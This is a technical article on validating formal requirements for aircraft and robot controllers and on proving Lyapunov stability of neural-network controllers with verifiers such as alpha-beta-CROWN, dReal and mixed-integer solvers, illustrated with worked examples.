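One of the ten problems was a neural network with two inputs, two hidden layers and one output. The researchers formalised all four of its requirements, but neither Kind 2 nor a second tool could decide any of them. The only requirement they print limits the error to 0.01 when the inputs equal the values in a reference table. A proof of that requirement would therefore not have limited the network's output for inputs between the table's entries.

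### A proof of the wrong requirement

Another Lockheed Martin requirement shows how simulation and counterexamples help correct a formula, and how the correction can itself be wrong. When an autopilot enters "roll hold" mode, it records a roll angle to maintain. If the aircraft is banked at more than 30 degrees at that moment, the recorded angle must be 30 degrees in the same direction.

Mavridou and colleagues first wrote this requirement with a condition that combined the mode and the bank angle. They tested it in FRET's simulator, where an engineer sets each variable's value at each step and sees whether the formula holds. They found that the requirement applied only at the step when the combined condition became true, which they had not intended. After two rewrites, the formula referred to the moment of entering the mode.

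Kind 2 then found a run in which the aircraft entered the mode at a roll angle of −90 degrees and the autopilot recorded 0 instead of −30. The model was using the roll angle from the previous step. The researchers changed the requirement to say that, above 30 degrees, the recorded angle must equal the previous roll angle, and Kind 2 proved it.

The new formula no longer contains the 30-degree limit. If the aircraft was banked at 60 degrees one step earlier, the formula requires the autopilot to hold 60 degrees. The researchers suspected that the model was incomplete or wrong, so the revised formula is probably best read as a description of the model. If an engineer kept only the final requirement and the word "valid", the record would not show the fault. Gacek and colleagues warn that engineers trying to complete a proof can edit component requirements until nobody can implement them.

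### Refining requirements for a NASA aircraft

In *Authoring, Analyzing, and Monitoring Requirements for a Lift-Plus-Cruise Aircraft*, Pressburger, Katis and colleagues checked realizability throughout as they wrote requirements for an electric aircraft designed to take off on lifting rotors and cruise on wings, with a propeller at the rear. The aircraft has four lift modes, from "wing-borne" to "thrust-borne", and the requirements include the speeds at which it changes between them. The researchers wrote 53 requirements from informal diagrams over eight months of part-time work. The study does not involve a neural network.

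An early version was realizable because it was incomplete. It stated when the aircraft must leave each mode but not that it must otherwise stay there. The researchers asked for an example run that satisfied every requirement, and in it the aircraft jumped from wing-borne to thrust-borne flight at 120 knots. They then added a "stay" requirement for each mode. A check for contradictions would not have found the omission, since leaving out a requirement only makes the rest easier to satisfy. Tools can also look for outputs that no requirement restricts. VALU3S's *Formal Requirements Validation*, a description of such methods, lists this check alongside realizability and vacuity, and notes that interpreting the results takes expertise.

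The next question was how fast the aircraft could change from wing-borne to thrust-borne flight. It started at 120 knots, could change speed by at most 10 knots per step and had to slow to a ground speed of 20 knots before entering thrust-borne mode. The requirements were unrealizable with a deadline of 10 steps but realizable with 11.

The researchers then added wind of up to 30 knots, which they expected to make the task impossible. With a 30-knot tailwind, even an aircraft with zero airspeed moves over the ground at 30 knots. The tool nevertheless reported that the requirements were realizable, and in its example run the aircraft flew backwards. Once they required the airspeed to be at least zero, the requirements became unrealizable. They restored realizability by reducing the assumed maximum wind to 20 knots, with a deadline of 13 steps.

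The backwards flight shows that the check treated airspeed as an output, which the controller may choose freely within the stated limits. No equation described how the rotors and wings produce that speed. The requirements are therefore realizable by a controller that can set its own airspeed, but showing that a real controller can meet them would need an additional argument based on the plant model.

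The researchers also generated three runtime monitors, programs that check requirements while the system runs, and tested them in a flight simulator. Two checked the control system and the third checked the wind assumption. Because the formulas require a condition to have held at every step so far, a monitor that detected a violation kept reporting it after conditions returned to normal, so the researchers added a reset button.

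### What a trained network can reveal

Engineers can also validate requirements by analysing a network after training. In conventional avionics testing, they measure how much of the code the tests run, partly to find behaviour that nobody asked for. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, points out that complete coverage is too easy to achieve for a neural network and cannot reveal missing requirements.

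His company, Collins Aerospace, analysed a collision-avoidance network developed by Boeing. The network took eight inputs, including the distance and angle to the other aircraft (the intruder), and commanded turns of up to 3 degrees per second. Training in simulation penalised it for coming within 2,000 metres of the intruder and rewarded it for returning to its route. The network had already flown in a controlled test with two aircraft.

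The analysts used Marabou, a solver that takes a network and a set of linear constraints and searches for an input that satisfies them. They looked for cases in which the aircraft is exactly 2,000 metres from the intruder and the network's command makes the distance shrink, even though another command would have prevented it. Marabou cannot handle trigonometric functions, so the analysts first worked out the geometry by hand. Suppose both aircraft fly at the same speed and the intruder is somewhere to the right. Let ψ be the intruder's heading minus the aircraft's own, and let a be the aircraft's turn to the right over the next second, both in degrees. To a first approximation, the distance shrinks exactly when

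a > ψ

Since a lies between −3 and 3, the network's choice matters only when ψ is in the same range. Marabou found violations in that range at every intruder angle the analysts sampled. In Cofer's summary, the aircraft failed to turn away from an incoming intruder at the minimum distance. It did, however, always turn away from an intruder flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away.

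The analysts blamed training, because the simulation seldom reached the 2,000-metre boundary with these headings. But the same inequality also points to a missing requirement. If ψ is −3 or lower, the distance shrinks whatever the network does, so "Always stay at least 2,000 metres apart" is unrealizable from such a state. The aircraft needs a requirement to begin turning earlier, while a turn can still help.

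The analysts also wrote down what they expected in six encounters. For example, the aircraft should turn when an intruder approaches head-on and stay on course when the intruder is far away. The network violated these expectations in five of the six encounters. The expectations are requirements, which the analysts wrote after training because they were asking what to check.

All of these checks apply to the network's response at a single moment, so they do not show whether the aircraft would reach the troublesome states in flight. That requires an analysis of the closed loop. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* (2023) reports such an analysis for five of the 45 networks in ACAS Xu, a standard collision-avoidance benchmark. The researchers had to propose the scenarios themselves, and the analysis guaranteed the aircraft's safety in all of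 them, including when its initial position was uncertain.

### Hazard analysis and expert review

Every check so far finds conflicts and gaps relative to what someone wrote down or thought to ask. If nobody mentions ice on the wings, the requirements can still be consistent, realizable and complete over the listed variables, but a proof that the controller meets them won't show how it behaves when there is ice.

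The usual reply is to derive the requirements from a hazard analysis, which starts from possible harm. *Plenty to FRET About* describes 146 requirements that came from such an analysis of a dressing robot. For the robot's own behaviour, the analysts used a list of guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. They considered each action and asked what would happen if, say, the robot omitted it or performed it late. The same method would suit the collision-avoidance network. Applying "omission" to a turn command means asking what happens if the aircraft does not turn when an intruder is close.

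Guide words make the search systematic, but analysts can apply them only to actions they have listed. Requirements from different hazards can also conflict. The realizability check of the robot's requirements found missing assumptions about its initial state in four of six categories. It also found that one requirement conflicted with two others. The first required the robot to confirm a command immediately when there was ambiguity or risk, while the other two required it to use more than one mode of communication first in certain conditions. The researchers proposed a correction and repeated the check, but they do not report the result of the second check.

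Expert review has similar limits. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) concerns rules that express social, legal and ethical norms. Its tool found 20 conflicts in rules that people had already reviewed carefully by hand. Each conflict involves two or three rules and arises only in particular situations. Reviewers are poor at searching through combinations of rules, though only they can judge whether a combination matters.

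They also have to supply numbers that no tool can check. One requirement was for the robot to detect potential collisions with the user "with a high level of accuracy". An expert with experience of laboratory dressing experiments helped the researchers set this at a probability of at least 0.9. The formal requirement therefore permits the robot to miss one potential collision in ten. FRET's realizability check ignores probabilities, so its result would be the same if the figure were 0.5 or 0.999.

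## What a stability proof has to establish

Suppose the requirements have passed these checks and include asymptotic stability, which means the pendulum must return to the upright position and settle there. With a fixed network, the plant model and the controller combine into one function, g(x) = f(x, π(x)), and each step of the closed loop is x(t+1) = g(x(t)). A stability proof must show that infinitely many endless trajectories all tend to the same point. Lyapunov's method reduces this to an inequality about a single step, plus some conditions that are easy to overlook.

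### Degrees of stability

An equilibrium x* is asymptotically stable if trajectories that start near it stay near it and converge to it. The first condition alone is called stability. Exponential convergence is stronger than asymptotic stability and requires constants C and r, with r < 1, such that |x(t) − x*| ≤ C rᵗ |x(0) − x*| for all starting states in some region around x*.

A frictionless pendulum hanging straight down is stable but not asymptotically stable, because after a small push it swings forever. Asymptotic stability does not guarantee how fast the state converges. A state of 0.1 tends to zero under the rule x(t+1) = x(t) − x(t)³, but is still about 0.02 after a thousand steps. The same state falls below 0.02 in three steps under x(t+1) = 0.5x(t), which converges exponentially.

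Stability is global if the system tends to x* from every possible state. Detailleur, Wahby and colleagues point out in *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) that limits on states or actuators may make global stability impossible for any controller. The practical question is then how much of the region of attraction an engineer can certify.

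A small example shows why. Take the plant x(t+1) = 1.5x(t) + u(t), whose state grows by half at every step if nothing acts on it. The controller pushes back with a force equal to x, but its actuator cannot push harder than 1. A network with two ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, computes this command exactly:

u = 1 − max(0, x + 1) + max(0, x − 1)

The closed loop halves the state when x is between −1 and 1. Above 1, the next state is 1.5x − 1, which brings x = 1.9 down to 1.85, leaves x = 2 unchanged, and sends x = 2.1 up to 2.15. The behavior below −1 is the same with the signs reversed, so the region of attraction is −2 < x < 2.

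### The Lyapunov theorem

Let S be a closed, bounded and forward invariant set with x* in its interior. Let V be a continuous function on S such that, for some κ between 0 and 1,

- V(x*) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other x in S;
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S.

Then x* is asymptotically stable and S lies in its region of attraction.

A trajectory that starts in S stays in S, so the inequality applies at every step and V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ V(x(0)), which tends to zero. For any ε > 0, the points of S at least ε away from x* form a closed, bounded set on which V is continuous and positive, so V has a smallest value m > 0 there. Once V(x(t)) falls below m, the state must be within ε of x*, and it stays there because V never increases along the trajectory, which proves convergence. V is also below m at all points close enough to x*, so a trajectory that starts at one of them stays within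 ε of x* at every step, which proves stability.

This argument depends on continuity, the first item on the 2002 NASA checklist. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a program that computes sound bounds for functions containing neural networks, states the theorem without requiring continuity or requiring S to be closed and bounded. Without these conditions the theorem is false. Take x(t+1) = 2x(t) on the whole number line, with V(0) = 0 and V(x) = 1/|x| elsewhere. From any nonzero starting state, V halves at every step while the state grows without bound. The omission seldom matters in practice, because networks with the usual activation functions are continuous and engineers work in bounded regions.

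The constant κ determines how fast V is guaranteed to decrease. With κ = 0.1, V falls below 1% of its starting value within 44 steps. To bound the distance from x to x*, the engineer also needs constants a and b such that a|x − x*|² ≤ V(x) ≤ b|x − x*|². The distance then shrinks at least as fast as √(b/a) (1 − κ)^(t/2), so x converges exponentially to x*.

Requiring a faster decrease can shrink the region that the proof covers. In the saturating example with V(x) = x², the required decrease holds out to about |x| = 1.81 with κ = 0.1, and out to 1.98 with κ = 0.01, close to the true limit of 2.

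In continuous time the model gives the state's rate of change, ẋ = f(x, π(x)), and the decrease condition becomes

∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x)

where ∇V is the gradient of V, and κ can be any positive number. The left side is the rate at which V changes along a trajectory, so V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−κt) V(x(0)), and the rest of the proof carries over. V now has to be differentiable, which a function built from ReLU neurons is not at its kinks.

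### Trajectories that leave the checked region

The theorem assumes that S is forward invariant. Checking that V decreases on an arbitrary region does not establish this, because a trajectory can leave the region in the same step that lowers V.

Consider a system with a position p and a speed q, and the rule p(t+1) = 2q(t), q(t+1) = 0. An engineer checks the box in which both lie between −1 and 1, using V = p² + 9q². The decrease condition holds throughout the box with κ = 0.1, since the next value of V, 4q², is never more than 0.9(p² + 9q²). The state p = 0, q = 1 moves to p = 2, q = 0. V drops from 9 to 4, but the state leaves the box, and outside it the engineer has checked nothing and the plant may follow a different rule.

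Detailleur and colleagues give a starker example, the plainly unstable system x(t+1) = 2x(t), checked for |x| ≤ 0.5 with

V(x) = (x − 2)²(x + 2)² / 5

This function is never negative, and it passes the decrease check because it has a local maximum at the equilibrium. As the state moves from 0.5 to 1, V falls from 2.81 to 1.8. A computer search that looks only for a non-negative, decreasing function can therefore return a false stability certificate for an unstable system.

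One remedy is to allow only functions whose minimum is at x*. The other is to require the region to be forward invariant, which Detailleur and colleagues prove is enough for the functions they search over. If V had its minimum at another point of an invariant region, the next state would also be in the region and have a lower value of V, which is impossible.

### The condition over a box

Verification programs usually accept a box B, meaning a range for each coordinate, whereas forward invariant sets tend to have curved boundaries. Requiring the decrease over the whole box is often too much to ask. For the saturating controller on the box from −1.9 to 1.9, with κ = 0.1, it fails near the ends. Li and colleagues instead choose a level ρ and check that every x in B satisfies

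V(x) ≥ ρ, or else both V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) and g(x) ∈ B

States with V(x) ≥ ρ pass the check automatically, so it proves nothing about them. The certified set is the rest of the box, S = {x ∈ B : V(x) < ρ}.

Take any x in S. Since V(x) < ρ, the other alternative must hold, so the next state g(x) is in B and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) < ρ. Thus g(x) is also in S, which makes S forward invariant. The theorem requires a closed set, and S may not be closed. But for any starting state x(0) in S, the states of B with V(x) ≤ V(x(0)) form a closed, bounded set that trajectories cannot leave, so the theorem applies to that set. Every trajectory from S therefore tends to x*, provided that V is continuous, zero at x* and positive elsewhere, and that x* is not on the edge of the box.

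In the example with position and speed, ρ = 2.25 works. If p² + 9q² < 2.25, then |q| < 0.5 and the next position is between −1 and 1. The certified set is an ellipse with both ends cut off by the sides of the box, so the condition g(x) ∈ B is necessary even though V falls everywhere. For the saturating controller, ρ = 3.24 certifies all states with |x| < 1.8, which is 90% of the true region of attraction.

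The shape of V limits what the method can certify. Bechihi and Kapnopoulos (2025), in *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems*, trained neural Lyapunov functions for two systems without controllers and compared them with quadratic ones. For the Van der Pol oscillator run backwards in time, a standard test case, the neural function gave the largest estimate of the region of attraction. It had the form

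V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)|² + (x − x*)ᵀP(x − x*)

where φ is a network and P is a positive definite matrix, which means that the second term is positive everywhere except at x*. Any φ therefore gives a V that is zero at x* and positive elsewhere, which leaves only the decrease to check.

In continuous time, a trajectory can leave the box B only by crossing one of its faces. The test for g(x) ∈ B is therefore replaced by the requirement that the velocity must not point outwards at any point on a face where V is at or below the chosen level.

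### Close to the equilibrium

Numerical checks are difficult near x* because V(x) and V(g(x)) are both zero at x*, so the margin between them shrinks to zero as the state approaches it. In the saturating example, the margin near zero is 0.9x² − (0.5x)². A program that bounds the two terms separately for x between 0 and h can prove only that the difference is at least −0.25h². The true difference is never negative, but the program cannot prove this on the interval that touches zero, however finely it divides the line.

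One way to avoid this problem is to leave out the centre and check only the ring between two levels of V, c₁ ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂. Li and colleagues do this for continuous-time systems. If the decrease holds on the ring and no trajectory can leave through the faces of the box, every trajectory that starts with V ≤ c₂ enters the inner set V ≤ c₁ and never leaves it. It enters within ln(c₂/c₁)/κ units of time, which is 6.9 when c₂ is a thousand times c₁ and κ = 1. In discrete time the engineer must also check the inner set, because a state there could jump across the ring in one step.

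This result does not establish convergence to x*. The state could circle inside the inner set forever, or come to rest at a point near x*, as a pendulum does when the network outputs a small constant torque. Li and colleagues write that, since the inner set is small in practice, the ring result "essentially proves" that the outer set is in the region of attraction. Entry into a small enough set is sufficient if the requirement is to settle within a stated distance of upright, but a proof of asymptotic stability must also show that the state converges to x* once it is inside the inner set.

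A tolerance leaves a similar gap. In an introductory example, Li and colleagues relax the decrease to V(g(x)) − V(x) < ε, where ε is a small positive number that handles the equilibrium. This lets V rise by nearly ε at every step. With ε = 0.000001, a million steps could raise V by almost 1, so the condition does not even keep the state near x*. Their accompanying code keeps the κ term and requires

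V(g(x)) < 0.9V(x) + 0.000001

On a forward invariant set, this condition forces V down towards 0.00001 or below, since V(x(t)) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵗ V(x(0)) + ε/κ. This bound is useful but does not establish convergence to the point. The paper presents the condition as a simplified version and gives the full box condition later.

### Closing the gap with a linear model

Closing the gap requires a separate argument for the region near x*, where the closed loop behaves almost like the linear system ẋ = A(x − x*). Here A is the matrix of partial derivatives of the closed-loop dynamics at x*. If all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts, x* is asymptotically stable. In discrete time, the corresponding condition is that all eigenvalues have magnitude below 1.

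The eigenvalues alone do not tell the engineer how far from x* the conclusion holds. A proof for the outer region and an eigenvalue test at the centre may therefore leave an uncovered zone between them. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, join the two with a second Lyapunov function, W(z) = zᵀPz, where z is the state measured from x* and scaled so that each coordinate of the box runs from −1 to 1. Their argument has three steps:

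1. They compute P so that, for the linear model, W falls at a rate of at least q|z|², for some q > 0.
2. The curvature of the true dynamics can offset this by at most K|z|³, where K depends on the second derivatives. W therefore falls wherever 0 < |z| < q/K.
3. Inside that ball they take the largest ellipsoid on which W is constant. No trajectory can leave it, and every trajectory inside tends to x*. The hole left by the outer check must fit within this ellipsoid, because a trajectory that enters the hole may come out again.

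Hu and colleagues applied this to a model of magnetic levitation, in which a network sets the voltage of an electromagnet to hold an iron ball at a chosen height. The state consists of the coil's magnetic flux, the air gap and the ball's momentum. The controller and the main Lyapunov function V each have one hidden layer of 80 tanh neurons. The researchers subtract the controller network's output at x* from every command, so that the equilibrium is exactly at x*.

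They used dReal, a solver that searches for violations of formulas about real numbers. It found none for V in the scaled box outside a ball of radius 0.04. At the centre, the largest real part of any eigenvalue was −7.4789. Near the target height, the slowest-decaying part of an error therefore shrinks by a factor of e about every 0.13 seconds. They calculated that the excluded ball could have had a radius of up to 0.0617, so 0.04 was small enough.

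The inner half of this proof is weaker than the outer half. The researchers estimated the second derivatives by taking the largest value across many sample points. This is not a sound bound, because a higher value may lie between the samples, though the argument would still hold if the true K were up to about 50% larger than the estimate. They also sampled only inside the hole, but the ellipsoid that contains the hole generally has to extend beyond it. Both problems look repairable with a sound bound on the second derivatives over a slightly larger ball. Until someone computes one, the levitation result is proved only outside the small ball and is supported by strong numerical evidence inside it.

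Bechihi and Kapnopoulos use the same V everywhere, so they don't have to fit a second ellipsoid around the excluded region near the equilibrium. They choose P to cancel the network's contribution to V near the equilibrium, which leaves a quadratic function known to decrease there. From bounds on the derivatives of the dynamics and on the network's weights, they derive a radius within which V is certain to decrease. In their experiments they set the excluded radius to 0.0001 and used dReal for the rest.

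### Replacing the activations with inequalities

The checks above start from a given V. Other methods search for V and prove its decrease in a single calculation. They describe each neuron with inequalities instead of evaluating the network.

The saturating controller is small enough to do by hand. Let w be the size of its push, so that the next state is 1.5x − w. As long as |x| ≤ 1.6, the push lies between 0.625x and x, and one quadratic inequality expresses this:

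(w − 0.625x)(x − w) ≥ 0

The goal is to show that V(x) = x² falls by at least 10%, or 0.9x² − (1.5x − w)² ≥ 0, for every pair (x, w) that satisfies the inequality. Subtracting four times the left side of the inequality gives

0.9x² − (1.5x − w)² − 4(w − 0.625x)(x − w) = 1.15x² − 3.5xw + 3w²

The right side is nonnegative for all x and w because 3.5² is less than 4 × 1.15 × 3. For any pair that the controller can produce, the subtracted term is also nonnegative, so the decrease cannot be negative. This certifies all states with |x| ≤ 1.6.

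For a larger network, a computer searches for coefficients of V and multipliers, such as the 4 above, that allow the remaining expression to be written as vᵀQv. Here v is a list of the variables and their products, and Q is a positive semidefinite matrix, meaning that vᵀQv is never negative. The unknown coefficients enter the expression linearly, so the average of two solutions is also a solution. The search is therefore a convex problem, called a semidefinite program, and standard solvers can find a solution without getting stuck at a merely local optimum.

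Some inequalities describe a neuron more precisely than others. For a ReLU neuron with input z and output y, three conditions describe the function exactly: y ≥ 0, y ≥ z and y(y − z) = 0. Tanh has no such polynomial description. A common substitute, which Detailleur and colleagues use as an example, requires y to lie between −1 and 1 and between 0 and z. At z = 2 the true output is 0.964, but the substitute permits any value from 0 to 1.

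V then has to decrease for every output that the inequalities permit, including those that the network never produces. If the engineer described the saturating controller only by "the push lies between 0 and x", the description would permit a push of zero, and no V could decrease. Restricting the states to |x| ≤ 1.6 made the proof possible. Everett notes that convex approximations of networks in general also become less tight as the set of inputs grows.

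The solver may fail to prove stability even with an exact description of the network, because it looks for a sum of squares and some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. V may also need terms of a higher degree than the engineer allowed. Limits are to be expected in any case, since deciding asymptotic stability is NP-hard in general, even when the controller has a single neuron. If the solver finds nothing, the engineer does not learn whether the loop is unstable or the inequalities are too loose. The box check, by contrast, can sometimes return a specific state at which the condition fails.

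Detailleur and colleagues list four limits of earlier methods of this kind, which had handled networks of up to several hundred neurons. The methods describe tanh and similar functions inexactly, they assume a feedforward network, they search a narrow class of functions V when proving local stability, and they optimise the size of the certified region only indirectly. The researchers address the tanh problem by replacing the function:

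y = cx / √(1 + (cx)²), with c = 1.171

This curve resembles tanh, and polynomial equations and inequalities describe it exactly once the analyst adds a variable for the square root. It helps engineers who are about to train a network, but analyzing an existing tanh network still requires an approximation.

They also extend the method to recurrent networks, allow a wider class of functions V, and treat the region as an unknown. This last change makes the problem nonconvex, because the unknown region now multiplies other unknowns. They therefore start from a small region obtained from the linearised loop and solve a sequence of semidefinite programs, each certifying a region at least as large as the one before. The sequence may stop short of the largest region the method could certify.

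The plant's dynamics have to be polynomial, which excludes the pendulum as it stands because the effect of gravity depends on the sine of its angle. An engineer could replace the sine with a polynomial and a bound on the approximation error, and V would then have to decrease for every error within that bound.

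## Checking the stability conditions by computer

The box condition turns a stability proof into a few inequalities that must hold at every state in a box. A verifier is a program that tries to settle them. For the decrease condition, it receives the formula

F(x) = (1 − κ)V(x) − V(g(x))

and has to determine whether F(x) is at least zero throughout the box. The formula contains the controller, the plant model and two copies of V, so it can be long even for a small system. Proving the inequality requires a sound lower bound, which is a number that F provably never falls below anywhere in the box.

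### Why the simplest bound fails

Suppose the task is to prove that

F(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5x + 0.1

is positive for all x from −1 to 1. It is, because the two ReLU terms add up to |x|, and F has its minimum of 0.1 at x = 0. With dozens of neurons in several layers, nobody can simplify the formula by inspection like this.

Interval arithmetic is the quickest way to get a sound bound. It replaces each term with its range and adds the ranges. Each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1, and −0.5x lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so F is at least 0 + 0 − 0.5 + 0.1 = −0.4. This bound is correct but does not show that F is positive, because interval arithmetic treats the terms as independent when they all depend on the same x. The linear term equals −0.5 only at x = 1, where ReLU(x) is 1, not 0.

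### Satisfiability solvers

A satisfiability solver searches the box for a counterexample, a state with F(x) ≤ 0. If it shows that none exists, then F(x) > 0 throughout the box.

For ReLU networks, a solver can split each neuron into two cases, positive input and negative input. Within each combination of cases, the network is linear and easy to check. In the example, F is 0.5x + 0.1 when x ≥ 0 and −1.5x + 0.1 when x ≤ 0, and both expressions are positive in their ranges. A network with n neurons has up to 2ⁿ combinations, though a good solver rules out many of them early.

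Plant models also contain sines and products. The dReal solver, which checked the magnetic levitation controller, handles these by cutting the box into smaller boxes and discarding those that cannot contain a violation. The user sets a tolerance, such as 0.001. If dReal reports no violation, that is a proof, but a reported violation may be a state where F is slightly above zero.

*Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) notes that these solvers struggle when one formula combines the controller, the plant, the sensors and V. Earlier work that relied on them produced only simple controllers.

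### Mixed-integer programming

Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, described the network with linear inequalities and yes-or-no variables. Take a ReLU neuron with input z between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. Its output y is exactly described by

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ uβ,  y ≤ z − l(1 − β),  with β equal to 0 or 1.

If β = 1, the inequalities force y = z and therefore z ≥ 0. If β = 0, they force y = 0 and therefore z ≤ 0.

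A mixed-integer solver then finds the largest violation of the decrease condition in the box. If this is zero, reached at the equilibrium, the condition holds everywhere in the box. Otherwise the solver returns the state with the largest violation as a counterexample, often with several others it found during the search.

This method requires every part of the formula to be piecewise linear. Dai and colleagues therefore trained another network to imitate the plant, so the proof applies to that network. The number of yes-or-no variables grows with the number of neurons, and in the worst case each new variable doubles the computation. Dai and colleagues also treated a largest violation of around 10⁻⁶ as zero because of the solver's numerical tolerance.

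### Linear bounds on one neuron

Linear bound propagation avoids the yes-or-no variables by giving up exactness. It replaces each ReLU neuron with two straight lines, one below the function and one above it. For an input z between l and u there are three cases:

- If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0.
- If l ≥ 0, the output is always z.
- If l < 0 < u, then αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any slope α between 0 and 1.

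The upper line joins the ends of the ReLU's graph at l and u. Letting β take any value between 0 and 1 in the mixed-integer description gives the same upper line, so the two methods start from the same approximation. The mixed-integer solver then restores exactness by trying β = 0 and β = 1.

Unlike an interval, a line is still a function of x, which allows terms to cancel. In the example, let the lower lines for ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) have slopes a and b. Then

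F(x) ≥ ax − bx − 0.5x + 0.1 = (a − b − 0.5)x + 0.1

With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the terms in x cancel and the bound is 0.1, which proves that F is positive. With a = b = 0, the bound is −0.4, no better than the interval bound. Any slopes that differ by more than 0.4 and less than 0.6 also work. A verifier can therefore fail to prove an easy inequality just because its slopes are poor. Li and colleagues explain that alpha-beta-CROWN can optimise the slopes. The "alpha" in its name refers to them.

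### The backward pass

In a network with several layers, the verifier works backward from the output to the input. To get a lower bound on F, at each ReLU layer it replaces a neuron's output with the lower line where the neuron's coefficient is positive and the upper line where it is negative, since a larger output then makes F smaller. At each linear layer, it uses the weights to write the layer's outputs in terms of its inputs. The result is a linear function of x, whose minimum over a box is at a corner and takes one line of arithmetic to find. The whole pass takes about as much computation as one gradient computation in training.

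The saturating controller from the previous section is small enough to show this. Its closed loop is

x(t+1) = 1.5x + 1 − ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(x − 1)

Suppose the verifier checks the interval from 0.5 to 1.5:

1. The input x + 1 lies between 1.5 and 2.5, so this neuron's output is exactly x + 1. The next state is therefore 0.5x + ReLU(x − 1).
2. The input x − 1 lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The upper line is 0.5x − 0.25, and the lower line with slope zero is 0.
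3. The next state is therefore at least 0.5x and at most x − 0.25.

Over the whole interval, the exact range of the next state is 0.25 to 1.25. Interval arithmetic on the original formula gives −0.75 to 2.25, which is too wide to show whether the state grows. The upper line shows that the state falls by at least 0.25 from every starting point in the interval. Since the state also stays positive, V = x² falls too.

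To draw the lines, the verifier needs the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron. It can compute them by running the same backward pass with that neuron as the output, or by interval arithmetic, which is faster but gives looser bounds.

The plant model needs bounds of the same kind. For a sine, Li and colleagues use tangents and lines joining two points of the curve. For a product xy with x ≥ p and y ≥ q, one lower bound is

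xy ≥ qx + py − pq

because (x − p)(y − q) cannot be negative. The pendulum's gravity term, which the polynomial method of the previous section could not accept, therefore causes no special difficulty here.

### Splitting the box

If the bound is not good enough, the verifier cuts the box in two and bounds F on each part, a method called branch-and-bound. In the small example, cutting at zero makes both neurons linear on each side, so the bound is 0.1 on both halves and no longer depends on the choice of slopes. Splitting also helps interval arithmetic, but less. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic and keeps halving the intervals that fail needs five pieces to prove the same result: −1 to 0, 0 to 1/8, 1/8 to 1/4, 1/4 to 1/2, and 1/2 to 1.

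With several state variables, the verifier must also choose which one to split. It could always cut the longest side of the box, but Li and colleagues usually prefer to multiply the length of each side by the absolute value of that variable's coefficient in the linear lower bound, and cut the side with the largest product. For example, if the angle has a range of 2 and a coefficient of 0.1, and the velocity has a range of 0.5 and a coefficient of 3, the products are 0.2 and 1.5, so the verifier splits the velocity even though its side is shorter. This rule usually helps but does not always choose the best cut.

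Yang and colleagues added a rule that favors cutting at the equilibrium, where F is zero. For the saturating controller near zero, with V = |x| and κ = 0.1, F is 0.9|x| − |0.5x|. To the right of a cut at zero, F is exactly 0.4x, so a linear bound proves that it is never negative there. A cut helps less when V is quadratic, because the linear bounds are not exact.

Under the box condition, the verifier can discard a piece of the box if V is at least ρ throughout it. For each remaining piece, it must prove that V decreases and that the next state stays in the box, and it can treat these as separate tasks. All these tasks are independent, so a graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of pieces at once.

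### Verified, falsified and unknown

Alpha-beta-CROWN first uses gradients to search for a violation. It starts from many states, moves each in the direction that makes the violation worse, and brings back any that leave the box. If this finds nothing, it computes a bound for the whole box, and then starts splitting. It continues to look for violations in the smaller pieces until it finishes or runs out of time. There are three possible results:

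- "Verified" means that the bounds prove the condition on every piece of the box.
- "Falsified" means that the verifier found a state where the condition fails.
- "Unknown" means that it reached its limit without finding a proof or a violation.

A closed loop can be stable even when the result is "falsified". The saturating controller with V = x² and κ = 0.1 fails the decrease condition at x = 1.9, although the trajectory from there tends to zero. A smaller κ or another V might pass.

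An "unknown" result is even less informative about the system. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, tried to verify a controller for a quadrotor (a four-rotor drone) and stopped without an answer after 12 hours. When they restarted the verifier from a partition of the box saved during training, it proved the condition for the same networks in 0.8 hours.

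### Training with counterexamples

Training a controller for performance and then looking for a V that proves its stability often fails. Researchers therefore usually train the controller and V together, in a loop:

1. Propose a controller and a Lyapunov function.
2. Search for states that violate the conditions.
3. Add those states to the training data and adjust both functions to reduce the violations.
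4. Repeat until the search finds no more, and then run the verifier if it was not already doing the searching.

Dai and colleagues used the mixed-integer solver for the search. They also tried a variant that keeps no training set and directly reduces the worst violation. After the solver finds the worst violation, they hold the yes-or-no choices fixed. The violation is then the solution of a set of linear equations, so they can calculate how it changes with the network weights.

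On small boxes, the two versions took these average times:

| Plant | States | Growing training set | Reducing the worst violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 8.4 seconds | 224 seconds |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 948 seconds | 1,005 seconds |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | No result after 5 days | 65.7 hours |

The researchers suspect that the growing training set worked poorly on the largest plant because the networks fitted the listed counterexamples and created violations elsewhere. In 12 dimensions, a list of states covers little of the box. The researchers call the comparison inconclusive. The figures for the largest plant come from only three runs, and those for the 2D quadrotor exclude two runs with the growing training set that had no result after six hours.

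Yang and colleagues replaced the solver with the gradient search, which takes less computation, and ran the verifier only after training. The search can miss violations, but this cannot produce a false proof because the verifier still checks the final networks. They penalised large weights, which makes the networks less steep and the bounds tighter. They also chose states that they wanted inside the certified region and added a penalty wherever V exceeded ρ at one of those states.

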